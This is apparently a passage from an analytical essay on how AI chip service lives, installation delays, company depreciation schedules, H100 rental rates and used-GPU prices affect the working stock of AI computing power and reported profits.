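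The general formula comes from adding up the vintages as before, where F is the current yearly output and g its growth rate. The chips made *a* years ago, from an output of F × e^(−g × a), are all still in service if *a* is less than the service life L, and all gone otherwise. Adding them up from age zero to age L gives:

stock ÷ output = (1 − e^(−g × L)) ÷ g

If output is flat, g is zero and the stock is L years of output. With a constant retirement rate, the equivalent formula was 1 ÷ (g + δ), and GATE's 30% rate gave a stock of 0.82 years of output at today's growth. That rate implies an average life of 3.3 years. If every chip lasted exactly 3.3 years, the stock would be 1.04 years of output, or 27% more, because no chips would retire earlier.

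The number of chips retired now depends on how many entered service L years ago, when output was F × e^(−g × L). So e^(−g × L) is the share of current output that only replaces retired chips:

| Growth of output | Stock ÷ output, 3-year life | Stock ÷ output, 6-year life | Extra stock with 6 years | Output that replaces retired chips, 3-year life | Output that replaces retired chips, 6-year life |
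|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times a year | 1.02 | 1.09 | 6% | 6.4% | 0.4% |
| 1.2 times a year | 2.31 | 3.65 | 58% | 58% | 33% |
| None | 3 | 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*Output is the current yearly rate. In a growing industry this is higher than total sales over the past twelve months.*

In the first row, a fleet of chips that last three years is about 25 days of growth behind a fleet of chips that last six. If the six-year fleet can run 100,000 AI researchers at once, the three-year fleet can run 94,000, provided that operators give the same share of each fleet to research.

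The extra stock equals the replacement share for a three-year life because both depend on three years of growth. In a six-year fleet, each of the three older vintages is smaller than the one made three years later by a factor equal to that growth. If output grows 2.5-fold a year, the factor is 2.5³, or about 15.6, so the older three add about 6.4% to the stock. If output only doubled each year, they would add 12.5%. Epoch AI used similar reasoning about second-hand chips, which its early-2025 count might have included twice. If owners sell their chips after three years and the total grows 2.3-fold a year, resold chips should make up less than a twelfth of the total.

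With steady growth, the fraction of all computing power ever sold that has left service equals the replacement share, e^(−g × L). That is 6.4% if chips last three years and 0.4% if they last six. Even with three-year lives, the real figure for the end of 2025 was below 6.4%, because the surge of 2023 made chips from 2022 an unusually small share of the total. Such small shares support Epoch AI's decision to ignore retirements. Uncertainty about the number of chips sold is at least as large, since the Blackwell shortfall alone could amount to 7 or 8% of the computing power counted in January 2026.

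### Why the growth rate stays the same

Like a constant retirement rate, a fixed service life makes the stock smaller without changing its long-run growth rate. With three-year lives, 93.6% of output adds to the stock, but the stock is also 93.6% as large as it would be if chips never left service. When Epoch AI shortened the average life in its early-2025 count from nine years to three, its growth estimate likewise stayed at 2.3 times a year.

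The dispute over three-year and six-year lives therefore has little bearing on how fast the number of AI researchers can grow at present. In a six-year fleet that grows 2.5 times a year, 60% of the computing power is less than a year old and 94% is less than three years old. The two sides disagree only about the remaining 6%. (At slower growth the older vintages are a larger part of the fleet, as the second row of the table shows.)

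A change in service life would affect growth only while it happened. If every operator kept chips for six years and then switched to three over a single year, the stock would grow by a factor of 2.35 that year instead of 2.5. Growth would then return to 2.5, with the fleet permanently 6% smaller than it would have been. A reduction that small would be hard to detect in Epoch AI's data even if the data included retirements.

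### The delay before a chip starts work

The time between a chip's sale and its first use has a larger effect. A buyer has to install the chip in a server and connect it to power and cooling, and the data center may be unfinished. In its early-2025 count, Epoch AI assumed a three-month delay, which it described as a loose guess, and also tried one month and six months. With these delays, its estimate of the total ranged from 3 to 5 million H100e, while growth stayed between 2.3 and 2.4 times a year. The newer database includes no delay, and Epoch AI warns that some of the Google and AMD chips it counts may not yet be running.

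If chips are installed after a delay of d years, the working stock is what it would have been d years earlier without the delay. When the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, a three-month delay makes it 20% smaller and a six-month delay 37% smaller, close to the earlier estimates of 16 million and 12 million H100e in operation out of 20 million sold. Cutting the service life from six years to three reduces the working stock by only 6%, the same as a 25-day delay. So for estimating how many AI researchers can work today, it is more useful to find out how quickly data centers install new chips than how long they keep old ones.

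A constant delay, like a constant service life, leaves long-run growth unchanged, but a lengthening delay slows growth. If a shortage of electricity or finished buildings raised the average delay from three months to six over one year, the working stock would only double that year, even if chip designers sold 2.5 times as much as the year before. The count of cumulative sales would show no slowdown, because it would include the chips sitting in warehouses.

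## Amazon, Meta and the dispute over three to six years in company accounts

The public argument about whether AI chips last three years or six has little to do with the size of the working stock. It is mostly about company profits, because the accounting life a company chooses for its chips changes the profit it reports each year. The largest cloud companies kept lengthening this period between 2020 and 2024. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued that the periods they used were much longer than the chips' real lives.

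### One chip on three schedules

Most large buyers use straight-line depreciation, which charges an equal part of the cost every year:

yearly charge = purchase cost ÷ accounting life

The part of the cost that the company has not yet charged is the chip's book value. For the $30,000 chip in the earlier example, three possible accounting lives give these figures:

| Accounting life | Yearly charge | Book value after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
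|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $10,000 | $20,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 5 years | $6,000 | $24,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| 6 years | $5,000 | $25,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 |

Suppose the chip runs for six years and brings in $12,000 a year after electricity and upkeep. Its owner reports a profit of $7,000 every year on the six-year schedule. On the three-year schedule, the owner reports $2,000 in each of the first three years and $12,000 in each of the last three. The total is $42,000 either way. A longer accounting life moves reported profit to earlier years without changing the chip or the cash it earns.

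A company that changes its estimate of a chip's useful life spreads the remaining book value over the new remaining life and leaves earlier years unchanged. For example, a chip three years into a five-year schedule might have a book value of $12,000, to be depreciated at $6,000 a year over the remaining two years. If the company then adopts a six-year life, it has three years left and charges $4,000 a year instead.

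National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) explains that US accounting rules treat a change in useful life as a new estimate, not the correction of an error, though the company must be able to support it with evidence. The rules also require each company to base its estimate on its own plans for its equipment, so two companies can use different lives for identical servers and both follow the rules.

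### Longer lives from 2020 to 2024

Amazon began the trend in January 2020, when it raised the accounting life of its servers from three years to four. theCUBE Research's *Resetting GPU Depreciation* attributes the change to slower improvement in processors and to Amazon's size, which let it find customers for older machines. Amazon added a fifth year in 2022 and a sixth in 2024. According to the filings collected in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, the 2022 change, which also covered networking equipment, reduced that year's depreciation by $3.6 billion. The 2024 change reduced depreciation for 2024 by $3.2 billion and added $2.5 billion to net income.

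Alphabet and Microsoft followed, both moving from four years in 2022 to six in 2023, according to theCUBE Research. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia GPUs, also went from five years to six in January 2023.

These changes are weak evidence about how long AI chips last. Amazon made two of its three extensions before the H100 reached customers, and based them largely on experience with ordinary servers. Sean (2026) points out in *GPU Depreciation Explained* that none of the large buyers reports GPUs on a separate line; AI chips are part of "servers and network equipment". A six-year life in these accounts is therefore an estimate for a mixed fleet that includes storage servers and network switches as well as H100s.

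### Amazon and Meta part ways

On 1 January 2025 Amazon cut the accounting life of some servers and networking equipment from six years back to five. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025 attribute the change to the faster pace of technology development, particularly in AI and machine learning. The change raised depreciation for the year by $1.4 billion and lowered net income by $1.0 billion. The added depreciation grew from $217 million in the first quarter to roughly $510 million in the fourth as Amazon bought more of this equipment.

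Amazon also decided in late 2024 to retire some equipment early. When a company plans to retire a machine early, it has to spread the remaining book value over the shorter time left. Data Center Dynamics reported a charge of about $920 million for that quarter, and Amazon expected the decision to reduce its 2025 operating income by about $600 million more. Its finance chief described the equipment only as "a subset" of its servers and network gear, so it may or may not have included AI chips.

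Amazon's early retirement of equipment is the only part of this dispute that takes machines out of service. The charges total about $1.5 billion, but the equipment originally cost more, because the charges cover only the cost that Amazon had not yet depreciated. If the average machine was four years into a six-year life, a third of its cost was left, so the equipment originally cost about $4.5 billion.

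On the same earnings call, quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *Amazon 4Q'24 Update*, Amazon extended the useful life of heavy warehouse equipment from ten years to 13, so it was not becoming more cautious about everything it owned.

Meta did the opposite in the same month, raising the useful life of most of its servers and network equipment to 5.5 years from the four to five it had used before. Meta (2025) expected the change to reduce that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion, compared with total depreciation of $15.5 billion in 2024. The actual reduction was $2.92 billion, which added $2.59 billion to net income, or $1.00 a share, according to the annual report quoted in Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*.

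That is a large saving for a change of about half a year. The equipment had cost Meta $68.4 billion by the end of 2024. If all of it had been new and on a five-year schedule, the change would have saved only about $1.2 billion a year. Most of the difference probably comes from older servers. The yearly charge for a new $30,000 server falls from $6,000 to about $5,450. For a server with one year left on a five-year schedule, the last $6,000 is spread over 18 months, so the yearly charge falls to $4,000. The reduction is larger still for servers on a four-year schedule.

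After the changes, Amazon used a lifetime of five years for some machines and six for others, and Meta used 5.5 years for most. These figures are closer than suggested by Patrick Feeley, who writes the newsletter *The Sip*. He calls them opposite conclusions about similar equipment and finds the disagreement more informative than most analysts' models. The companies also use their servers differently. Amazon rents many of them to customers who can switch to a newer chip, whereas Meta runs its own services on its machines and can decide when an old one is no longer good enough.

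The latest annual reports give the following lives:

| Company | Accounting life of servers | Most recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 or 6 years | Some servers cut from 6 years to 5, January 2025 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most | Raised from a range of 4 to 5 years, January 2025 |
| Alphabet | Generally 6 years | Raised from 4 years, 2023 |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | Raised from 4 years to 6, 2023 |
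| CoreWeave | 6 years | Raised from 5 years, January 2023 |

*The current lives are from Sean's summary of the annual reports, and the changes at Alphabet and Microsoft from theCUBE Research. Microsoft publishes only a range for its equipment.*

Some smaller companies that specialise in renting out GPUs are more conservative. In its 2025 comparison, theCUBE Research listed Lambda at five years and Nebius at four. It expects the large cloud companies to settle on five as well.

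In July 2026, Microsoft announced a bigger change, extending the accounting life of its data center and office buildings from 15 years to 25, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*. The change also affects how Microsoft classifies future leases, and its capital expenditure forecast takes this into account. Analysts who estimate chip purchases from capital expenditure therefore have to watch for changes in that figure that are unrelated to chips.

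### Burry's $176 billion

Burry, who became famous for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 financial crisis, estimated on 10 November 2025 that the large cloud companies would understate their depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. He argued that they replace AI hardware every two to three years but spread its cost over four to six years in their accounts. His fund had recently disclosed options that gain value when Nvidia's share price falls, so he had a financial interest in the matter.

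An understatement of $176 billion over three years is plausible if the short lives are right. Each year, a three-year schedule charges a third of a server's purchase cost and a six-year schedule charges a sixth, so the gap for servers less than three years old is a sixth of their cost per year. The understatement averages about $59 billion a year, which would require roughly $350 billion of such servers. At the end of 2025, Meta alone had servers and network equipment that had cost $98.0 billion.

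The argument is weaker when it infers how long a chip lasts from how often companies replace them. A company that buys the newest chips every two years may be keeping the old ones in use as well. Shivaram Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia Business School, similarly notes in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (2026) that replacing chips quickly does not prove that the old ones have lost their value.

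Burry could answer that a chip loses value even when nobody replaces it. One measure of that value is replacement cost, which is what a company would pay today for the same computing power. At GATE's starting rate of hardware progress, replacing the computing power of the $30,000 chip would cost about $22,800 after one year and $13,100 after three. The six-year schedule gives book values of $25,000 and $15,000, which are somewhat too high. The three-year schedule gives $20,000 and zero, and its error after three years is much larger than the six-year schedule's.

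The comparison depends on the speed of progress. For the three-year schedule to be closer at the end of the third year, the cost of computing power would have to fall by more than 37% a year, compared with 24% at GATE's rate. Market prices can also depart from replacement cost, because they depend on shortages, electricity and the kinds of work that a chip can do. (The resale price of an H100 can drop below half the price of a new one by its third year, according to press reports cited by National Law Review.)

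If chips lose value fastest at the start, a company could keep the six-year life and charge more of the cost in the early years. US accounting rules permit any systematic and rational depreciation method, and straight-line depreciation is only a convention. So Burry could be right that early depreciation is too low even if he is wrong that the chips last three years.

Rajgopal also describes a loose accounting safeguard. Under US rules, a company must write equipment down if the cash it expects from using and eventually selling it is less than its book value. Suppose the $30,000 chip is three years old and has a book value of $15,000. If its owner expects $6,000 a year for three more years, the total is $18,000 and no write-down is required, even if the chip would sell for only $8,000. If the expected cash falls to $4,000 a year, the total is $12,000 and the owner must write the chip down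 to its $8,000 market value, a loss of $7,000. Companies usually apply the test to groups of equipment, so profits on some machines can mask losses on others, and managers make the forecasts themselves.

### Replies from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta

Nvidia replied to Burry that its customers depreciate its chips over four to six years, based on how long the chips last and how heavily customers use them. Part of this reply is circular, because the customers' accounting practice is what Burry was criticising. Usage records would be better evidence, but the companies that hold them have published very little. Nvidia also has an interest in long chip lives, since a buyer will pay more for a chip that earns money for six years than for one that earns it for three.

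According to the Russian technology site iXBT, in *Nvidia* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the company's GTC conference in Berlin in October 2026 that the real service life of its GPUs had risen from about four years to eight or more. He credited continual software updates and the growing demands of AI applications. His claim is a forecast for the chips that do most of today's AI work, because a GPU that was eight years old at the time had entered service in 2018, long before the H100.

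Even if Huang is right, the stock of working chips today is barely larger as a result. With chip output growing 2.5 times a year, extending every chip's service life from six years to eight would increase that stock by about a third of one percent.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued at the DealBook Summit on 18 November 2026 that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer. Microsoft owns a large fleet of chips, and longer chip lifetimes mean lower yearly costs in its accounts.

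Software improvements are a better reason to expect more AI labor from old chips than to depreciate them over more years. Suppose an old chip can run 10 AI agents and a new one can run 30. If better software doubles both numbers, the old chip runs 20 agents, but the new one runs 60 and is still three times as productive. If competition then halves the price of each agent's work, the old chip earns the same as before. Software extends a chip's economic life only if demand grows enough to support the price, or if the improvements help old chips more than new ones.

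Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects his company to keep using GPUs for a while after it has fully depreciated them. Feeley reports that he said this on a podcast released on 12 October 2026, where he also claimed that an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier because computing power was still scarce. He too had reason to sound confident, because two weeks later Meta priced a sale of $37.5 billion of new shares, which *Meta, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes.

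Feeley himself doubts that the scarcity will last. He points out that electricity may be the real limit on a data center, in which case its operator could remove a working chip to make room for a more efficient one. None of the replies addresses such replacements, which would reduce the working stock even if every chip could run for eight years.

### Rajgopal's three questions about Meta

Rajgopal thinks the debate mixes up three questions: whether companies spread the cost of their chips over too many years, which would overstate their profits; how much they have to spend just to maintain their position; and whether the investment earns more than it costs to fund. A company can depreciate a chip sensibly and still have made a bad investment in it, so evidence that old chips still work is not enough to answer any of these questions.

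The maintenance question is the closest to the stock rule. But the small share of output that replaces retired chips is only enough to keep the same computing power in service. Rajgopal uses the investor Warren Buffett's broader definition of maintenance, which includes the spending a company needs to keep its competitive position. An AI company whose rivals double their fleets every year may have to double its own, and most of that spending would then count as maintenance even if no chip ever failed.

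Rajgopal reconstructed Meta's fleet of AI chips from public data to find out how much an outsider can learn, and put his assumptions in a public spreadsheet. He chose Meta because it has disclosed more about its chip counts than its rivals and does not rent out computing power, which makes its figures easier to interpret.

That advantage may not last. In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis discussed Meta as a possible seller of computing power. It also estimated that most of the capacity Meta was adding came from third parties, through leased data centers and rented cloud services. The chips Meta rents may run its AI researchers, but they appear in another company's accounts.

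Meta's balance sheet shows that the original cost of its servers and network equipment rose from $68.4 billion to $98.0 billion during 2025. Meta therefore added at least $29.6 billion of equipment that year, and more if it also removed some. By cost, at least 30% of the total was less than a year old at the end of 2025. The new equipment probably made up a larger share of computing power, since newer chips provide more operations per dollar.

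The accounts also list construction in progress, which includes equipment that has not yet entered service. Meta's rose from $26.8 billion to $50.5 billion in the same year. A chip waiting for its data center does no research, and it does not reduce reported profit because companies start depreciating these assets only when they put them to use. The category also includes unfinished buildings, so it is only a rough guide to the delays described in the previous section.

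Rajgopal wants Meta to publish a table of its chip fleet that investors could audit. If the table showed how many chips of each vintage were still in service, forecasters could calculate retirements instead of guessing at a rate.

### Why profits are more sensitive than the stock

The argument over accounting lives is so heated partly because spending is growing fast, and fast growth is also what makes service lives matter so little to the working stock. Suppose a company's spending on chips grows at a continuous rate g, measured in dollars this time, and its accounting life is L. By the same formula as for a fixed service life, the purchases still on its schedule add up to (1 − e^(−g × L)) ÷ g times current yearly spending. The company charges 1 ÷ L of that total each year:

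depreciation ÷ spending = (1 − e^(−g × L)) ÷ (g × L)

| Growth of spending | Depreciation as a share of spending, 3-year life | 6-year life | Extra depreciation with 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 42% | 24% | 78% |
| 1.2 times a year | 77% | 61% | 27% |
| None | 100% | 100% | None |

If spending doubles every year, a company that switches from six years to three reports 78% more depreciation once it has settled into the new schedule. If spending is flat, annual depreciation equals one year's purchases under either schedule. The stock of working chips, by contrast, is most sensitive to service life when chip output is flat. So at present the choice between three and six years can change reported profits by tens of billions of dollars while hardly changing how many AI researchers could work at once.

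When spending stops growing, the understatement that Burry describes reverses. A company on a six-year schedule still has to charge half the cost of its three-year-old chips, and it can no longer count on a growing fleet to bring in more revenue. If the chips have stopped earning money by then, the company has to write off that remaining cost at once.

### From profits to purchases

A change in the accounting life of chips could affect how many a company buys, even though it doesn't take any out of service. Higher reported profits may support the share price, which lets the company raise more money from each new share, and may make lenders more willing to lend. Lower reported profits could have the opposite effects. Meta's share sale shows how much such funding can matter even to a very profitable company.

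A reduction in purchases would affect AI labor more than a change in service lives. If companies bought 10% fewer chips than planned every year but output still grew 2.5-fold a year, the working stock would eventually be 10% smaller, equivalent to a delay of about six weeks. Halving service lives from six years to three would cause a delay of 25 days. A lasting drop in growth would have a much larger effect. If output grew 2-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, then after three years output would be about half what it would otherwise have been, and the stock would be about a third smaller.

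There is little sign so far that accounting changes have had such effects. Amazon forecast capital expenditure of about $100 billion for 2025 in the same round of results in which it announced its shorter lives. Its cloud business's quarterly depreciation rose by two-thirds between early 2025 and early 2026, from $4.4 billion to $7.3 billion, but its operating profit also grew. Meta's $2.9 billion saving was under 5% of the $60 to 65 billion it planned to invest that year, and it was not cash that Meta could spend on chips. Both companies also disclosed the effect of their changes, so investors could adjust for it.

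Companies that depend on borrowing are probably more exposed, because lenders can refuse to finance the next purchase. Lenders should look mainly at customer contracts and the chips' resale value if the borrower failed, but an unexpected write-off could reduce their confidence. OpenAI and Anthropic rent chips, so they do not choose the accounting lives, but their supply depends on whether the owners can keep raising money.

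A chip's accounting life can also influence when a company retires it. If a company retires a chip three years into a six-year schedule, it reports a loss on whatever part of the remaining $15,000 it cannot recover by selling the chip, and a manager may keep the chip running to avoid this. Once the book value reaches zero, there is no loss to report, and the chip seems to cost nothing beyond electricity and upkeep. Book value is not a good reason to keep or retire a chip, because the company has already spent the purchase price.

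## H100 rents and used-chip prices: losing value while still working

Accountants fix a chip's book value in advance, but its market price depends on what customers will pay to rent or buy it. That price can fall sharply even while the chip does as much work as before.

Suppose an old chip can run two AI researchers at once, while a new chip can run six and rents for $6 an hour. Each researcher on the new chip costs $1 an hour, so nobody who can rent a new chip will pay more than $2 an hour for the old one. A year later, a still better chip runs 12 researchers for the same $6. The old chip still runs two researchers, but it can now earn at most $1 an hour. Its owner's profit falls by a larger percentage than the rent because the electricity bill stays the same. If the old chip costs 50 cents an hour to run, the profit drops from $1.50 to 50 cents an hour.

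### Two ways to count the same chips

Economists measure capital in two ways for this reason. The OECD's 2009 manual *Measuring Capital* distinguishes the net capital stock, which is the market value of all the assets in use, from the productive stock, which weights each asset by how much it can still produce. The productive stock determines the flow of capital services, which for chips is the computing they do in a year. AI research labor depends on that computing, so the working stock K is a productive stock. An H100 in service counts as one H100e whether it would sell for $30,000 or $3,000.

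The two counts can diverge widely over time. The table follows a hypothetical chip that earns $20,000 in rent in its first year and costs $4,000 a year to run. Better chips lower its rent by about 28% a year. The example ignores interest and assumes a buyer pays the sum of the chip's remaining profits.

| Year | Computing power, H100e | Rent | Profit after running costs | Value at start of year |
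|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $20,000 | $16,000 | $38,100 |
| 2 | 1 | $14,500 | $10,500 | $22,100 |
| 3 | 1 | $10,500 | $6,500 | $11,600 |
| 4 | 1 | $7,600 | $3,600 | $5,100 |
| 5 | 1 | $5,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| 6 | 1 | $4,000 | $0 | $0 |

At the start of the fourth year, the chip has 13% of its original value but all of its original computing power. If a forecaster used the market value of a fleet of these chips to estimate how many AI researchers it could run, the estimate would miss most of them.

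The value also falls by a larger percentage each year, from 42% in the first year to about 70% in the fourth, even though the rent falls at a steady rate. The running cost doesn't fall with the rent, so it takes up a growing share of what the chip earns. The chip also has fewer profitable years left, which would lower its price even if nobody made a better one.

### From price-performance to value loss

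The 28% in the table comes from the rate at which new chips improve. Price-performance, which GATE calls hardware efficiency, is the computing power that a dollar buys. If it rises by a fraction p each year, the same computing power costs 1 ÷ (1 + p) as much to buy new a year later, so:

yearly value loss = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + p)

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) uses an improvement in computing power per dollar of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. That is a factor of 10^0.14, or about 1.38, so each dollar buys 38% more computing power every year. Existing computing power then loses 1 − 1 ÷ 1.38, or about 28%, of its value a year, which compounds to 62% in three years and 86% in six. GATE's slower starting rate of improvement gives a loss of about 24% a year.

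This calculation assumes that customers who find an old chip too expensive can buy a new one instead. That seems to have been roughly true for the H100 until late 2025.

### The H100's rent since 2023

According to Latent Space's *$2 H100s*, the H100 first rented for about $4.70 an hour, and the price went above $8 as AI startups rushed to train their models. Those prices were for short rentals, and most large customers sign contracts for a year or more and pay less per hour.

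The price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* covers both spot and contract rentals. The composite index averages prices across cloud companies and online marketplaces, which SemiAnalysis combines with its surveys of contract prices. The one-year figures show the middle half of the contract prices, and renters usually pay a quarter of the rent in advance.

| Period | Composite index | One-year contract | Midpoint |
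|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | $2.70–3.40 | $3.05 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 | $2.98 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 | $2.35 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.00 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 | $1.95 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 | $1.78 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.35 |
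| April 2026 | – | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 |

*US dollars per H100 per hour.*

Until October 2025, the one-year rent fell about 21% a year and the composite index fell about a third a year. The 28% annual decline implied by price-performance lies between the two. The one-year rent then rose almost 40% in five months, returning to its spring 2024 level.

The composite index barely moved during that rise, probably because it includes posted prices. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, cloud companies that rent out chips by the hour usually keep the price fixed and let the number of idle chips vary. By February 2026 they had no H100s left to rent by the hour, so the posted price was a poor guide to what customers would have to pay. The one-year figures come from a monthly survey of more than 100 cloud companies and customers. SemiAnalysis sells this data and arranges some rentals,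 so it has better information than most analysts but also a commercial interest in the market.

The rise continued after April. In October 2026, Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* cited SemiAnalysis as saying that the rent on one-year contracts had risen 60% over the past year, which puts it at roughly $2.70 to $2.80 an hour. A separate index of transactions stood at $2.74 in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Advertised rates were much higher, with a median of $3.53 across 36 listings. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that H100 rents also rose in the last full week of November.

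These figures support Mark Zuckerberg's claim that month that the H100 had gained value, at least if he meant what it could earn. Elon Musk went further, telling SpaceX investors that H100s now rent for more than they did when they were new, according to Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore*. That isn't true of the typical contract, whose $2.74 rent is about 10% below the one-year rate of early 2023 and far below the first short-term prices. But SemiAnalysis knows of customers who renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had signed two or three years earlier.

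Rents for newer chips rose much more. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports a comparison by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, based on figures from Ornn Data, which tracks GPU prices. Since January 2026, rents had risen 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 (a Blackwell chip), and 160% for the H200 (an H100 with more and faster memory). The H100's rent therefore fell 39% relative to the B200's in less than a year. Better chips were apparently still making the H100 obsolete, but the price of all computing power rose so quickly that its rent went up anyway. The large gap between the H100 and the H200 suggests that much of the H100's disadvantage is its smaller memory.

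### Brightman's case for three years

Chris Brightman, a partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates, argues that AI hardware loses its economic value in about three years. *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) reports his calculation that an H100 earned a profit of $36,000 in its second year, a return of 137%. By its fourth year it was losing more than $4,400, a return of −34%, and the results soon got worse. New chips do far more computing per watt, so companies with a limited supply of electricity want to replace old chips even when they still work.

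The second-year profit of $36,000 is hard to reconcile with contract prices. It averages $4.11 for every hour of the year, and the rent would have to be higher than that to cover the owner's costs. One-year contracts in 2024 were priced well below that. Only short-term rents were high enough, and the chip would have needed customers for nearly every hour of the year.

The fourth-year loss depends more on which date's rents Brightman used. An H100 installed in early 2023 reached its fourth year in 2026, and a loss of $4,400 that year is about 50 cents an hour. The one-year rent rose by about $1 an hour between October 2025 and October 2026. Updating the calculation to October 2026 rents would turn the loss into a profit of about $4,500 if the original rents were from October 2025, but would still leave a loss of about $1,000 if they were from March 2026. Brightman's case would have looked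 much stronger in October 2025, when the one-year rent was 44% below its early-2023 level and most observers expected it to keep falling.

By the standard Tully describes, a chip's economic life ends when its revenue no longer covers depreciation, running costs and the cost of capital. But the owner has already paid for the chip. Suppose that $6,000 of the yearly cost is depreciation. A chip with a reported loss of $4,400 then still brings in $1,600 more than its other costs, which the owner would lose by switching it off. Three years may be a fair estimate of how long an H100 earned enough to justify its purchase price, but it underestimates how long an owner has reason to keep one running.

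Brightman also estimates that only about a third of the big cloud companies' spending expands their capacity, with the rest needed just to maintain it. If chips have a three-year service life, replacing retired ones would take two-thirds of chip output only if output grew by about 14% a year. Output has recently grown by a factor of 2.5 a year, and at that rate replacements take 6.4% of it.

Brightman's two-thirds estimate is still too high when measured in dollars instead of computing power. Tully gives AI capital expenditure as $250 billion in 2024 and $650 billion in 2026, or growth of about 61% a year. At that rate, spending three years ago was about a quarter of spending today. Three-year straight-line depreciation would equal about 53% of current spending, which is much closer to Brightman's figure. He seems to have estimated how much companies must spend to replace lost value, which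 is far more than they need to spend to replace lost computing power.

### What used chips sell for

Feeley would watch used-chip prices more closely than company accounts or the share of chips in use, because managers can't set them. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected such prices from eBay listings for two older Nvidia chips, the 16-gigabyte V100 and the 40-gigabyte A100. They fitted each set of prices with this curve:

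price = launch price × e^(−(t ÷ τ)^β)

Here t is the number of months since the chip's release, and τ is the age at which the price has fallen to 37% of its launch level. The chip loses the same percentage of its value every year if β is 1, and a growing percentage if β is larger than 1. For the V100, τ is 48.3 months and β is 2.43. For the A100, τ is 61.7 months and β is 4.66.

| Years since release | V100, fitted curve | A100, fitted curve | Constant loss of 28% a year |
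|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61% | 92% | 38% |
| 4 | 37% | 73% | 28% |
| 5 | 18% | 42% | 20% |
| 6 | 7% | 13% | 14% |

*Share of the launch price that remains.*

By March 2026 an A100 sold for $1,900, or 16% of its $12,000 launch price, an average loss of 27% a year. That is almost exactly the rate that price-performance implies. A V100 sold for $60, or 0.6% of its $10,000 launch price, an average loss of 48% a year. The difference fits the invented example, where a chip's price falls fastest when its rent is close to its running costs.

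The early parts of both curves are unreliable. Few used chips are sold in bulk until three or four years after release, so Cao and colleagues had only the launch price to fix the curve before then. The A100's apparent loss of just 8% in three years is therefore a guess. The later part of the V100 curve also looks doubtful. It gives a price of about $700 in May 2024, but Cao and colleagues bought V100s that month for $215 each, though they may have paid less because they bought in bulk.

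Extending the A100 curve by a year gives a price of about $280 in March 2027. A price that low would be surprising if the shortage lasts, since Andreessen Horowitz found that A100s cost more to rent in autumn 2026 than in January.

Cao and colleagues put the price of a used H100 at $18,500 in March 2026, about 58% of the roughly $32,000 that a new one cost in 2024. If the chip was three years old, it had lost about 17% of its value a year. A loss of 28% a year would have left it worth about $12,000.

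Multiplayer.it also cites the data company Silicon Data, which found that used A100s and H100s sell for well above the values implied by three-year or five-year straight-line depreciation. Under both schedules, a six-year-old A100 is worth zero, so any sale price would exceed its implied value. The B200 was quoted at 158% of its original price, so buyers were paying a large premium for a chip that they could use immediately.

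### A cluster of 128 second-hand V100s

A $60 chip can still do useful work. Cao and colleagues built DumpsterCluster from 128 used V100s and ran language models on it for a year. The other parts, including the processors and network cards, were also second-hand. The cluster cost about $32,000 in 2024, roughly the price of a single new H100, and would have cost about $22,000 in March 2026.

One of the models was a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. It is much too large for the memory of one V100, so Cao and colleagues divided its layers among up to 80 chips. Each chip processes its part and passes the result to the next. Ordinary processors handle the transfers in the background so the GPUs can keep computing.

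| Hardware | Price | Tokens per second | Tokens per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 V100s, used | $7,680 | 1,512 | 12 |
| 8 A100s, used | $46,400 | 8,642 | 1,080 |
| 8 H100s, used | $148,000 | 19,885 | 2,490 |
| 8 B200s, new | $600,000 | 37,045 | 4,630 |

*Results for the 70-billion-parameter model on a workload with long inputs. The B200 price is for a complete system, and the other prices are for the GPUs alone. The A100s have 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the B200s ran newer software than the A100s and H100s.*

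The V100 figure is exactly eight times the 189 tokens per second that Cao and colleagues report for 16 V100s, so they may have scaled it up from the smaller system.

One H100 did the work of about 210 V100s, but only 17 on a much smaller model with 8 billion parameters. The H100's peak rate of calculation is about eight times the V100's. A V100 performs as many operations per second as it did when it was new, but AI models have become too large for its memory. If AI researchers need large models, a V100 can support much less research labor than its share of the world's H100-equivalents suggests. Part of its fall in price therefore reflects a loss of usefulness for this work.

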